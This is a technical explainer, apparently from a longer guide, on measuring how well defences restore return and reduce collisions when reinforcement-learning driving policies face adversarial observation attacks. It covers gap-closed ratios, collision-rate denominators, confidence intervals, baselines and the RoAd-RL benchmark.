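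Whether the penalty is worth that loss depends on how often attacks happen. It adds 4,485.5 points in an attacked episode and loses 880.0 in a normal one, so it raises average return only if an attacker interferes in more than about 16% of episodes, a threshold that recovery percentages do not show.

An average can also hide how much a defence lowers performance when there is no attack. RECLAIM's defence lowered clean success by only 1.25 points on average over four groups of tasks. Success rose from 75% to 80% in three groups, but fell from 50% to 30% in the group with the longest tasks. For the three filters on the highway, the loss in clean return is unknown. If the filtered policy earned 20 points on clean observations, the filters would account for most of the 12.25 points still missing, whereas if it earned 30, the attack would account for nearly all of them.

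### Recovering return and preventing crashes

The gap-closed formula also works for collision rates, because its differences are then all negative and the signs cancel. On the highway, PCA reduces the collision rate from 0.50 to 0.26. The clean rate is 0.03, so PCA closes 0.24 of the 0.47 gap, or 51%. It closes 5% of the return gap.

| Defence | Highway: return gap closed | Highway: collision gap closed | Merge: return gap closed | Merge: collision gap closed |
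|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 3% | 53% | 55% | 44% |
| Autoencoder | 4% | 55% | 55% | 44% |
| PCA | 5% | 51% | 57% | 44% |
| Average of the three | 51% | 87% | 95% | 99% |

For the single filters, the difference is smaller in the merge scenario and reversed, with more return restored than safety. A claim that a defence "recovers half the performance" is therefore unclear unless it specifies return or safety. The 82% fall in collisions that Mohan and colleagues report for the average of the three is a different measure again, because it compares 0.09 with the attacked rate of 0.50 and leaves out the clean rate.

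### How precise is a recovery figure?

C, A and D are estimates, and their errors all enter the ratio. If the three are independent and their standard errors are small compared with the gap, the standard error of gap closed, g, is roughly

SE(g) ≈ √(SE_D² + g² · SE_C² + (1 − g)² · SE_A²) / (C − A)

The error in D counts in full. The error in C matters more as g approaches 1, and the error in A matters more as g approaches 0. All three errors are then divided by the gap, so the same errors have ten times the effect when the attack lowers the return by a tenth as much.

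It is doubtful that the standard deviations Mohan and colleagues report for the highway describe the spread over 100 drives. If they do, the standard errors of C, A and D are 2.10, 0.41 and 1.13. The formula then gives a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, so the 51% recovery has a 95% interval of about 38% to 63%. This interval covers only random variation in traffic for one trained network.

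To include the luck of training, researchers need several training runs, and they should resample whole runs, since drives with the same network are not independent evidence about the training method. Here is an invented example in which someone trains five policies and tests each one in all three conditions, with the same run-time filter:

| Training run | Clean (C) | Attacked (A) | Defended (D) | Gap closed |
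|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 4 | 25 | 78% |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | 21 | 64% |
| 3 | 28 | 9 | 16 | 37% |
| 4 | 32 | 4 | 12 | 29% |
| 5 | 29 | 8 | 16 | 38% |
| Mean | 30 | 6 | 18 | 50% (from the means) |

The bootstrap, a standard resampling method, draws five runs at random from these five, with repeats allowed, and keeps each run's three returns together. One draw might be runs 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5. Its mean returns are 30.2, 5.8 and 18.8, so its gap closed is 13.0 / 24.4, or 53%. Usually a computer repeats this thousands of times and cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. With five runs there are only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible draws, and going through all of them gives:

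| Quantity | Estimate | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gain | 200% | 100% to 373% |
| Retention ratio | 60% | 47% to 72% |
| Gap closed | 50% | 33% to 68% |

Relative gain is by far the least certain, because it divides by the smallest of the three means. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, since a bootstrap from five runs tends to understate the uncertainty. The t-distribution, which allows for the small sample, gives an interval of about 22% to 78% for gap closed.

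If the defence retrains the policy, the defended and undefended runs use different networks, so the resampling should draw the two groups separately and keep only C and A together. If C − A is near zero in some draws, the ratio will swing between huge positive and negative values and should be replaced by D − A in points, with an interval.

What a bootstrap interval covers depends on what was resampled. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that one defence beats another by 2.4 points on average, with an interval from 0.4 to 4.9. That interval comes from resampling 21 attack settings, so it shows that the advantage does not depend on any one of these attacks, but not that it would hold after retraining. The better defence's success rate in its worst attack setting was 77.5%, give or take 6.0 points over three training seeds.

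### When one percentage is enough

Gap closed is the most useful single figure for comparing run-time filters on the same trained policy under the same attack, if the attack clearly lowers the return. The filters share the same C and A, so the percentage places them on a scale from no recovery to full recovery. For a retrained policy, retention relative to the undefended policy's clean return is easier to interpret, as long as the undefended policy's return under attack is also reported. Relative gain is not very useful for either purpose.

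Even a well-chosen percentage can mislead without the raw returns. A defence that lifts the highway return from 29.00 to 29.83, with a clean return of 30.63, also closes 51% of the gap, but the attack had lowered the return by only 1.63. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* gives the full information in four numbers. Its undefended policy succeeds in 95.8% of clean episodes and 2.5% of episodes in the worst attack setting, and the better defence achieves 95.0% and 77.5%. From these, a reader can work out that the defence closes 80% of the gap and lowers clean success by 0.8 percentage points. The relative gain of 3,000% is the most impressive figure they yield, but the least informative.

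## Collision rate

A collision rate needs no weights for speed or comfort, because it counts only crashes. It does need a denominator, and three are common:

collision rate per episode = episodes with a crash / all episodes

collision rate per kilometre = collisions / kilometres driven

collision rate per hour = collisions / hours driven

Mohan and colleagues report the collision rate per episode. In highway-env a crash ends the episode, so each episode has at most one. In CARLA, a more detailed simulator of city traffic, a car can keep driving after a collision and have several more.

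### Per drive, per kilometre or per hour

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a single 1,130-metre route in CARLA. When an attack blurred every camera image, both systems crashed and neither finished the route:

| | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| Drives with a crash | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
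| Collisions | 11 | 2 |
| Distance driven | 733 m | 104 m |
| Collisions per kilometre | 15 | 19 |

Interfuser looks safer per drive, with less than a fifth as many collisions as the other system. It looks more dangerous per kilometre, because it got stuck after less than a tenth of the route. The share of drives with a crash is the same for both. One drive each is far too little to show which system is safer. Interfuser's two collisions in 104 metres are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2 to 70 per kilometre.

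The hourly collision rate equals the rate per kilometre times the speed, so it favours slow cars. Suppose two cars each crash once every 10 kilometres, one driving at 47 kilometres per hour and the other at 40. The faster car has 4.7 crashes per hour and the slower one 4.0, although they are equally likely to crash on any given trip. Time is a natural denominator when engineers study how long a system runs before it fails. For example, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that, in the worst case, the modelled car has an accident within 9,100 hours with a probability of just over 3%. At a constant rate, that is about one accident in 300,000 hours.

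A collision rate per episode is harder to judge because it depends on the length of the episode. Mohan and colleagues' policy crashed in 3% of drives without an attack. If each drive lasted 40 seconds, the simulator's default, that is nearly three crashes per hour of driving.

On real roads, the amount and kind of driving matter just as much. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault. Up to June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 180 injury crashes, and the total will keep growing as the cars drive more, even if they become safer. Human crash rates also vary by city, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate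 of 0.67 is 90% below the human rate there but only 66% below the human rate in Phoenix, so the company adjusts its human benchmarks to the areas where its cars drive.

Even a crash rate is unreliable when it is based on few miles. IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million miles was 68% lower than that of human drivers. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

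### Seven policies at a left turn

For a fixed task, such as crossing one junction, the collision rate per episode is a sensible choice because every car drives the same route. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* uses it for an unprotected left turn, in which the car must find a gap in the oncoming traffic. The experiment runs in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The policy receives 26 numbers: the car's speed and heading, and the distance, direction, speed and heading of six neighbouring vehicles. It outputs one number, the acceleration. The top speed is 15 metres per second, and an episode lasts at most 30 steps.

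The attacker earns a reward only when the car crashes. At each time step it decides whether to attack and, if so, sets a target acceleration for the car. A gradient method then makes 50 small updates to find a change within ±ε that moves the policy's output towards that target. The attacker may interfere in at most five time steps per drive.

The researchers call their defence CARRL, short for criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning. It trains the attacker and the driving policy in turns. Because attacks are rare, CARRL stores attacked and normal experience separately and draws half of each training batch from each store. The comparison includes three standard training methods (PPO, SAC and TD3), two that add safety measures (SAC_Lag and FNI), and DARRL, which trains against an attacker that interferes at every step. According to the paper, each method had five training seeds, with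 500 test drives per seed. The average collision rates and speeds were:

| Method | Crashes, no attack | Crashes, ε = 0.03 | Crashes, ε = 0.05 | Crashes, ε = 0.07 | Speed, no attack (m/s) | Speed, ε = 0.07 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00% | 82.17% | 87.33% | 90.00% | 12.97 | 13.39 |
| SAC | 10.83% | 56.67% | 87.00% | 90.83% | 12.81 | 13.32 |
| TD3 | 12.67% | 57.67% | 82.50% | 89.50% | 12.76 | 12.79 |
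| SAC_Lag | 3.67% | 31.83% | 50.50% | 61.33% | 12.68 | 11.42 |
| FNI | 0.00% | 56.33% | 76.67% | 87.33% | 12.62 | 13.29 |
| DARRL | 18.33% | 51.83% | 57.83% | 65.17% | 12.73 | 12.00 |
| CARRL | 0.00% | 3.67% | 4.40% | 38.67% | 10.98 | 11.28 |

PPO never crashes in clean traffic, but at the smallest attack size it crashes in 82% of drives, more than any other method. A perfect record without an attack is therefore very weak evidence of robustness. DARRL withstands the larger attacks better than PPO, but crashes in 18% of drives without an attack. The researchers think its training included too little clean traffic.

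CARRL has a much lower collision rate than the others at the two smaller attack sizes. At an attack size of 0.07, its rate is still the lowest, but it crashes in more than a third of drives. Its advantage also holds at other traffic densities. In lighter traffic, its success rate is between 26.5 and 41.5 percentage points above that of the best alternative.

### The price of caution

CARRL is also the slowest of the seven. In clean traffic it drives 15% slower than PPO, so it needs about 18% more time to cover the same distance. The researchers say the slower speed is a well-justified trade-off for more cautious and stable driving where safety is at stake, and they point out that CARRL still completes every clean drive.

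The extra caution is a reasonable defence if attacks are likely. Without an attack, it brings no measurable benefit, since PPO and FNI drive faster and don't crash either. It also fits poorly with the paper's reason for concentrating on critical moments, which was to avoid unnecessary caution during the rest of the drive.

Low speed probably doesn't explain all of CARRL's advantage. At an ε of 0.07, SAC_Lag drives at almost the same average speed as CARRL but crashes in 61% of drives, compared with CARRL's 39%. But an average over the whole drive may hide differences in speed at the junction, and SAC_Lag's speed varied a lot between training runs. A PPO policy with a speed limit of 11 metres per second would be a more direct comparison.

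Researchers should also report the success rate, which here is the share of drives in which the car reaches its target lane without a collision. Some drives end in neither success nor a collision, usually because time runs out. In the table above, CARRL's success and collision rates always add up to 100%, so its caution did not cause any drives to time out.

That changes when the attacker can interfere at every step. The researchers compared CARRL with a version trained against this continuous attack. They report that CARRL had a 26.83% lower collision rate and a "slight 6.5% drop" in success. If both figures are percentage points, as elsewhere in the paper, CARRL had about 33 points more drives that ended in neither success nor a crash, and much of the fall in crashes came from cars that failed to complete the turn. This is better than crashing, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction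 still isn't safe.

When Sahu and colleagues simulated strong electromagnetic interference with the cameras, Transfuser got stuck after 0.26% of the route, or about three metres, with no collisions and a perfect infraction score. Even without an attack, Interfuser made so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time after 74% of the route, also with no collisions.

A very cautious car can lower its collision risk by driving slowly, keeping a large distance and never overtaking, but it may hold up the traffic behind it. Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025) discuss this trade-off in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, and therefore set a target speed of 16 metres per second for their motorway tests. A common target speed makes collision rates easier to compare, as long as the researchers also check that the cars reach it.

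### One score for crashes and progress

CARLA's benchmarks combine safety and progress in a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. Under the older rules, this factor starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a fixed value below 1, such as 0.6 for a collision with another vehicle. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) showed that this scoring can reward a car for stopping early.

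Under the newer rules, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the factor is

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ · nⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is their weight, 0.7 for a collision with a vehicle. Here are both scores for an invented car that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route:

| Car stops after | Collisions | Older score | Newer score |
|---|---|---|---|
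| 1 km | 1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 km | 2 | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 5 km | 5 | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 10 | 0.6 | 12.5 |

Under the older rules, the car scores highest if it stops after two kilometres. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses a normalised score on long routes for this reason. The newer rules remove that incentive in this example, and *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that collisions now also lower the score by interrupting the car's progress. But the newer score also has a weakness, because a car that stops after one kilometre without hitting anything gets 10 points, fewer than the car that completes the route with ten collisions.

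How a benchmark treats slow driving can also change the score considerably. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares two sets of rules for Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 220 short routes. One multiplies the driving score by 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly. The other reports speed separately and allows more time. Hydra-NeXt, a driving model, scores 65.89 under the first and 73.86 under the second.

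A combined score is useful for ranking entries in a competition, but it can't show whether a defence prevented crashes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) does better by reporting, alongside the score, safety violations per kilometre and separate counts of blockages, time-outs and departures from the route.

### Percentage points and percentages

The abstract of *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* states that CARRL reduces the collision rate by "at least 22.66%". This figure is the difference between SAC_Lag's 61.33% and CARRL's 38.67% at the largest attack size, so it should be in percentage points. The relative reduction is 22.66 / 61.33, or 37%.

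| Attack size | Best other method | CARRL | Difference in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.03 | 31.83% | 3.67% | 28.16 | 88% |
| ε = 0.05 | 50.50% | 4.40% | 46.10 | 91% |
| ε = 0.07 | 61.33% | 38.67% | 22.66 | 37% |

The paper's introduction describes the 3.67% collision rate as a "46.1% reduction". The 46.1 is also in percentage points, and it is for the next attack size, where the collision rate was 4.40%.

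Mohan and colleagues' 82% fall in collisions is a relative figure, so it can't be compared directly with CARRL's range of 22.66 to 46.10 percentage points. In percentage points, their fall is 41, which is within that range.

Relative changes also depend on whether one counts crashes or successes. At the largest attack size, CARRL has 37% fewer crashes than SAC_Lag and 59% more successes, though both figures describe the same difference of 22.66 percentage points. Points are easier to interpret because they give the number of crashes avoided per 100 drives. A relative figure is more useful when rates are very low, since a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% is only a tenth of a point but halves the number of crashes. It is safest to report both policies' collision rates, so that readers can calculate either the point difference or the relative change.

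### How much a hundred drives can show

If test drives are independent and the policy has a fixed probability p of crashing in each one, the number of drives with a crash out of n follows a binomial distribution. The observed share of drives with a crash, p̂, then has a standard error of about √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The simplest 95% interval is p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly for rare crashes. For three crashes in 100 drives, it runs from −0.3% to 6.3%, and for no crashes it has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids both faults:

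centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. If Mohan and colleagues' collision column does show the share of drives that crashed, their highway results have these intervals:

| Condition | Crashes in 100 drives | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| FGSM, no defence | 50 | 40.4% to 59.6% |
| FGSM, autoencoder | 24 | 16.7% to 33.2% |
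| FGSM, average of three filters | 9 | 4.8% to 16.2% |

The averaged filters clearly lead to fewer crashes than the undefended policy, and very probably fewer than the autoencoder. A hundred drives are too few to rank the single filters, which had crash counts of 24, 25 and 26, or to show how close the averaged filters come to normal safety. In the merge scenario, the filtered policy crashed twice under attack and the undefended one crashed once without an attack. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate of up to 7.0%, so recovery is not necessarily near-perfect. Four times as many drives would roughly halve the width of the confidence intervals.

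When there are no crashes at all, a shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper limit. A policy with crash probability p gets through n drives without a crash with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

so with 95% confidence the true rate is below 3% after 100 crash-free drives and below 0.12% after 2,500. Wu and colleagues tested three driving systems for 30 drives each without an attack and saw no collisions, which rules out only rates above about 10% for each system. Even 0.12% would be a poor record for a left turn. It means one crash in 833 turns, and someone who makes three such turns a day would reach that number in about nine months.

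The limit of 0.12% assumes that CARRL's clean result comes from 2,500 drives, which is doubtful. With five runs of 500 drives, every average would be a multiple of 0.04 percentage points, and 3.67 is not. All the collision and success rates in the main comparison, except CARRL's at an ε of 0.05, fit three runs of 200 drives. With 600 drives, the upper limit for a crash-free result rises to 0.5%.

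A binomial interval describes only one fixed policy, and pooling drives from several policies doesn't change that. In the left-turn experiment, SAC's clean collision rate averaged 10.83%, with a standard deviation of 9.00 points between training runs. Variation in traffic alone would produce a standard deviation of only 1.4 points with 500 drives per run, or 2.2 with 200. Most of the variation must therefore come from differences between the trained policies, which more test drives with any one policy would not reveal.

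### What a crash count leaves out

A collision rate counts every collision equally, whether it scrapes a bumper or kills a pedestrian. *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA* states that existing measures generally can't compare the severity of different failures, and *Quantitative Evaluation for Driving* (QED) is one attempt to fix this. CARLA's newer rules give collisions with pedestrians a weight of 1.0, with vehicles 0.7 and with fixed objects 0.6. These weights depend on what the car hit but not on how fast it was going.

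Even such rough categories add information. In Sahu and colleagues' blur test, the published penalties imply that Transfuser hit five vehicles and six fixed objects, while both of Interfuser's collisions were with fixed objects. A success rate doesn't measure severity either, because it treats every failed drive alike, as *PlanT 2.0* points out about Bench2Drive. In simulations that end at the first crash, researchers could at least record the impact speed and the type of object hit.

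The count also includes crashes that were not the policy's fault. If the car brakes normally and another driver runs into it, the drive counts as a crash. This may be unfair to the policy in a test without an attack. Fault matters less under an attack, because the attacker may have caused the car to brake for no reason, and a defence should prevent that.

The collision count excludes near misses. A common measure of these is time to collision, the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In the example observation from highway-env, vehicle 2 is 8 metres ahead and 1.5 metres per second slower. If it were in the same lane, the time to collision would be 5.3 seconds. Under an observation attack, researchers must calculate this from the simulator's true state, because the attacker may have altered the distances that the policy receives.

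Near misses are useful because they are much more common than crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) estimates the probability of a real crash at between one in a billion and one in a million per time step. The relative error of an estimated crash rate is roughly 1/√k for k observed crashes, so an error of 10% requires about 100 crashes, or about 100 million time steps at one crash per million. *Simulating the Unseen* argues for learning from near misses and from simulations of how they might have ended. This can provide far more data, but the result depends on how realistically the simulation turns near misses into crashes.

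### Finding rare crashes

Similar numbers apply to a policy that fails rarely in simulation. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a walking robot, Go2, that fails in 0.036% of runs. Observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs. The paper instead uses importance sampling, which tests dangerous situations more often than they normally occur and then corrects for this:

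estimated failure rate = (1/N) · Σ Wᵢ · fᵢ

Here N is the number of runs, and fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. The weight Wᵢ is the probability of the situation under normal conditions divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose one drive in 1,000 begins with a lorry pulling out just ahead, and a tester makes half of 100 drives begin this way. Each of these 50 drives has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and each ordinary drive has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998. If 20 of the lorry drives end in a crash and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimate is 20 × 0.002 / 100, or 0.04%. A normal test of 100 drives would probably have had no crashes. But a single crash in an ordinary drive would add two percentage points and raise the estimate about fiftyfold, so the method works well only if the tester knows which situations cause most of the crashes.

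When that condition holds, importance sampling can require far fewer runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tested a simulated car that has to brake behind another, with a true collision probability of 0.845%. Ordinary sampling needs 100 times as many runs to reduce the error about tenfold, but with importance sampling the error fell almost in proportion to the number of runs. In a second test, with a drone, the method's model of the dangerous region missed some failures.

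*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two related search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system in simulation. The methods found failures where ordinary random testing had found none. Such a search can show engineers what to fix, but estimating a failure rate from the results requires weighting each failure correctly.

An adversarial attacker also pushes the car towards rare failures, but it provides no weights to correct for their rarity. Nobody knows how often a disturbance like the one in the left-turn experiment would occur on a real road, so PPO's collision rate of 82% can't be converted into crashes per kilometre or per year. It can still be compared with the rates of other policies under the same attack.

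## Baselines and control conditions

To interpret PPO's 82% collision rate under attack in the left-turn experiment, readers need to know how often PPO crashes without an attack and how other policies perform under the same attack. Researchers who propose a defence choose these comparisons themselves, and a poor choice can make a useless defence look good.

### The four basic conditions

The smallest useful test runs the policy alone and with the defence, each with and without the attack. The highway experiment by Mohan and colleagues fills three of these four cells:

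| Mean return | No attack | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30.63 | 5.87 |
| Policy with the averaged filters | not reported | 18.38 |

Without an attack, the policy's return of 30.63 shows that it had learned to drive and had a substantial return to lose. The attack reduced the return to 5.87, and the filters raised it to 18.38 while the attack continued. The missing baseline is the return with the filters but no attack, which would show how they affect normal driving. The filters may lower that return, but they may also raise it, for instance by preventing needless lane changes. In that case, part of the gain under attack has nothing to do with the attack.

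With the four returns written C, A, C_D and D as before, the part of the gain that concerns the attack is

damage undone = (C − A) − (C_D − D)

Reward recovery is the loss that the attack causes without the defence, minus the loss it causes with the defence. A defence that adds the same number of points with and without the attack scores zero, because it has not reduced the loss. But a defence that makes the car brake to a halt whatever it observes scores very well, because the attack can no longer lower its return. Readers therefore need the difference and all four returns, with and without the attack, for both the defended and undefended policies.

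Testing a defence without an attack is sometimes enough to show that it is inadequate. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, two defences that the researchers added after training succeeded in fewer than 60% of episodes without an attack. The researchers left both out of a figure, partly for this reason, but kept their results in the main table.

A filter that runs only after an alarm needs a different test on clean data. In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe such a filter for traffic lights. It reconstructs the traffic state after a separate detector flags the sensor data. They apply the filter directly to attacked data so that the detector's mistakes don't affect the result. This is a fair way to study the filter, but in use its effect on normal traffic also depends on how often the detector raises false alarms.

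### Random noise of the same size

The four cells can show that a defence works, but not why. The policy may be so fragile that any disturbance makes it crash, and the attacker's knowledge of the gradient adds nothing. Testing the policy with random noise of the same size as the attack checks for this.

Suppose the network slightly prefers one action to another. A small change δ shifts this preference by about Σ gᵢ · δᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the preference for input i. An attack that picks every sign to push the same way gets the full sum, while random signs partly cancel:

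best choice of signs: ε · Σ |gᵢ|

random signs, typical size: ε · √(Σ gᵢ²)

FGSM shifts the policy's preference between actions five times as far as random signs do if all 25 numbers in a highway-env observation matter equally, but the two shifts are the same size if only one number matters. A policy that does as badly under random signs as under FGSM has a general problem with noise, and a new defence should then have to outperform an ordinary noise filter.

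Random noise used as a baseline must match the attack in size. FGSM normally moves every input by exactly ε, whereas noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε moves each input by only half as much on average. Adding either ε or −ε to each input, with equal probability, gives a fairer comparison. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* draws its noise from a sphere of radius 0.05. If the policy receives 26 numbers, as in the CARRL study of the same left turn, this noise changes each by about 0.01, while the attacker may change each by 0.05. The paper also reports only how far the noise shifted the car's actions, not how often the car crashed. Schott and colleagues avoid the size mismatch by scaling a random perturbation to a fixed length, and they use this perturbation as a baseline for two gradient attacks.

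A random-error control is especially clean when part of the attack is already random. In *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) pick at random which car receives a false reading and which neighbour the reading concerns. Their attacker chooses only the errors, within fixed limits, so replacing those errors with random ones from the same limits isolates the effect of the attacker's choice.

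Testing a defence only against random noise can badly overstate its robustness. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) measures a cost that rises with unsafe behaviour. On a task called CarCircle, matched random perturbations produced a cost of 48 for the ordinary policy and between 0.1 and 15 for adversarially trained policies. Under the paper's learned attack, the adversarially trained policies had costs of 65 to 72. Researchers should therefore report results for noise and attacks separately. Li and colleagues' headline figure, a 6.77% fall in average travel time, pools the two, so readers can't tell which the filter handles better.

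### Testing the parts of a defence

When a defence combines several parts, each may need its own test. Mohan and colleagues tested their three filters singly and all together, but not in pairs. The random-noise filter adds a little noise to the attacked observation, so replacing its output with the attacked observation itself would show whether the noise contributes anything to the average.

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* includes a good control, a version of CARRL that differs only in being trained against the continuous attack. CARRL did better than this version both without an attack and under the sparse attack. This result supports the claim that concentrating on a few critical moments helps, whereas a comparison with an entirely different method could not have supported it.

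An adversarially trained policy has often had more training overall, which could itself explain some or all of the improvement. The simplest control trains the original policy on clean observations for the same number of additional steps. A stricter control adds random noise during those steps. If adversarial training still works better than both, neither the extra training nor the presence of disturbances can explain the advantage.

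*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its baselines from QMIX, a method for training teams of agents, with separate versions trained under random observation noise, under FGSM and against a learned attacker. The results in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* suggest that the choice of training condition can matter a lot. Under its attack, the policy trained with uniform noise had a cost of 71.9 on CarCircle and 259.2 on a drone task. The lowest costs with adversarial training were 65 and 108, so training against an attacker may have helped much more on the drone task.

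### Drivers that follow a rule or ignore the traffic

Testing a simple rule-based driver shows whether the task needs a neural network. highway-env already contains one, since its other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model by default. This formula sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Researchers can give this driver the same disturbed observations. They could also add a crude defence by having the rule treat every car ahead as a metre closer than it appears, because with an ε of 0.01 and the scaling of the example table, where 100 metres counts as 1, a car's apparent distance is wrong by at most a metre.

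A policy that ignores its observations is a very useful baseline because no observation attack can affect it. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) moved the joints of simulated walking and swimming robots in fixed rhythmic patterns, without sensors. This method has about a dozen adjustable parameters and did about as well overall as PPO on five standard tasks. SAC did better on most of them, but its performance fell quickly when the researchers added noise to a single sensor.

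Raffin and colleagues trained SAC with noise on one sensor, which made it much more robust. They conclude that the policy had learned to ignore the sensor, which was not needed for good results. Someone who saw only the improved score might have thought the policy could correct false readings.

In highway-env, the equivalent baseline is a car that always chooses "slower". The Farama Foundation's documentation lists target speeds of 20, 25 and 30 metres per second, so this car settles at 20. Under the reward formula in Farama's source code, it earns 0.67 per second in the leftmost lane and 0.73 in the rightmost. Over 40 seconds without a crash, it scores about 28 points on average, out of a possible 40. A policy trained under the default settings should clearly beat this score before anyone studies its robustness.

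### The RoAd-RL benchmark

RoAd-RL, which Mohan, Kriegl and Schön published in June 2026, is a much larger experiment than the same group's three-filter study. They trained six policies, one with each of DQN, PPO and SAC in each of two simulators: highway-v0, the standard motorway scenario of highway-env, and LunarLander, in which a small spacecraft has to land.

They tested each policy with three attacks: FGSM, PGD with ten steps, and JSMA, which by default changes the two most influential inputs at a time. The six run-time defences in the published results are:

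- smoothing, which averages the last three observations
- median smoothing, which takes each input's median over the last five
- Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01
- feature squeezing, which rounds each input to one of 16 levels
- outlier clipping, which limits unusually large or small values
- an adversarial detector, which replaces suspicious observations with the last one it considered clean.

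At each of the five perturbation budgets, from 0 to 0.05, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön ran 40 episodes for each of three evaluation seeds, or 600 episodes for every combination of policy, attack and defence. The score is the area under the return–ε curve, divided by the same policy's clean result. Here are some of the scores:

| Policy and attack | No defence | Smoothing | Gaussian noise | Feature squeezing | Outlier clipping | Detector |
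|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.728 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander PPO, PGD | 1.428 | 1.316 | 1.884 | 1.675 | −16.4 | −11.7 |
| LunarLander SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.556 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway DQN, FGSM | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.933 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| Highway PPO, FGSM | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway SAC, FGSM | 1.002 | 0.541 | 1.001 | 0.987 | 0.318 | 0.153 |

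Many defences did more harm than the attacks. Adding a defence raised the policy's score in only 12 of the 72 combinations of attack and defence for the DQN and SAC policies. The clearest case is SAC on the highway, where the attacks had no measurable effect, but smoothing reduced the score by almost half and the detector reduced it by about 85%.

The detector's results for the LunarLander DQN are almost the same under all three attacks, between −2.018 and −2.027, which suggests that the detector itself caused nearly all of the damage. The defended policy's clean return would confirm this. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön must have measured it, because every sweep includes a budget of 0 and their 192 combinations also include separate runs without an attack, but their results table doesn't report the clean return from either.

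The PPO policy for LunarLander was weak, so its score of up to 1.47 under attack was not a sign of robustness. Its best average over 200 training episodes was 122.5 points, compared with 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC, and the researchers describe it as close to a random policy. Its clean return during testing was probably far below 122.5, because at 122.5 a score of −16.4 would mean an average of about −2,000 points per landing, nearly four times as bad as the worst DQN result. Dividing by such a small clean return turns ordinary changes into very large ratios.

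The benchmark also gives the SAC policies an easier test. For policies with continuous actions, ε limits the total length of the change, whereas for the others it limits the change to each input. With 25 inputs and an ε of 0.05, the attacker can make a change of total length 0.25 against DQN but only 0.05 against SAC. The SAC policy's high scores on the highway are therefore hard to compare with DQN's.

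### A score of exactly 1.000

PPO on the highway scored 1.000 under every attack, with every defence and with none. It is more likely that this policy hardly responds to its input than that it is robust. A policy that uses its observations well could resist small attacks, but at least one of the defences would probably still change its return, since the same defences badly hurt SAC and slightly changed the results for DQN. RoAd-RL sets the traffic in each episode from a fixed seed, so a policy that always takes the same actions gets exactly the same return every time.

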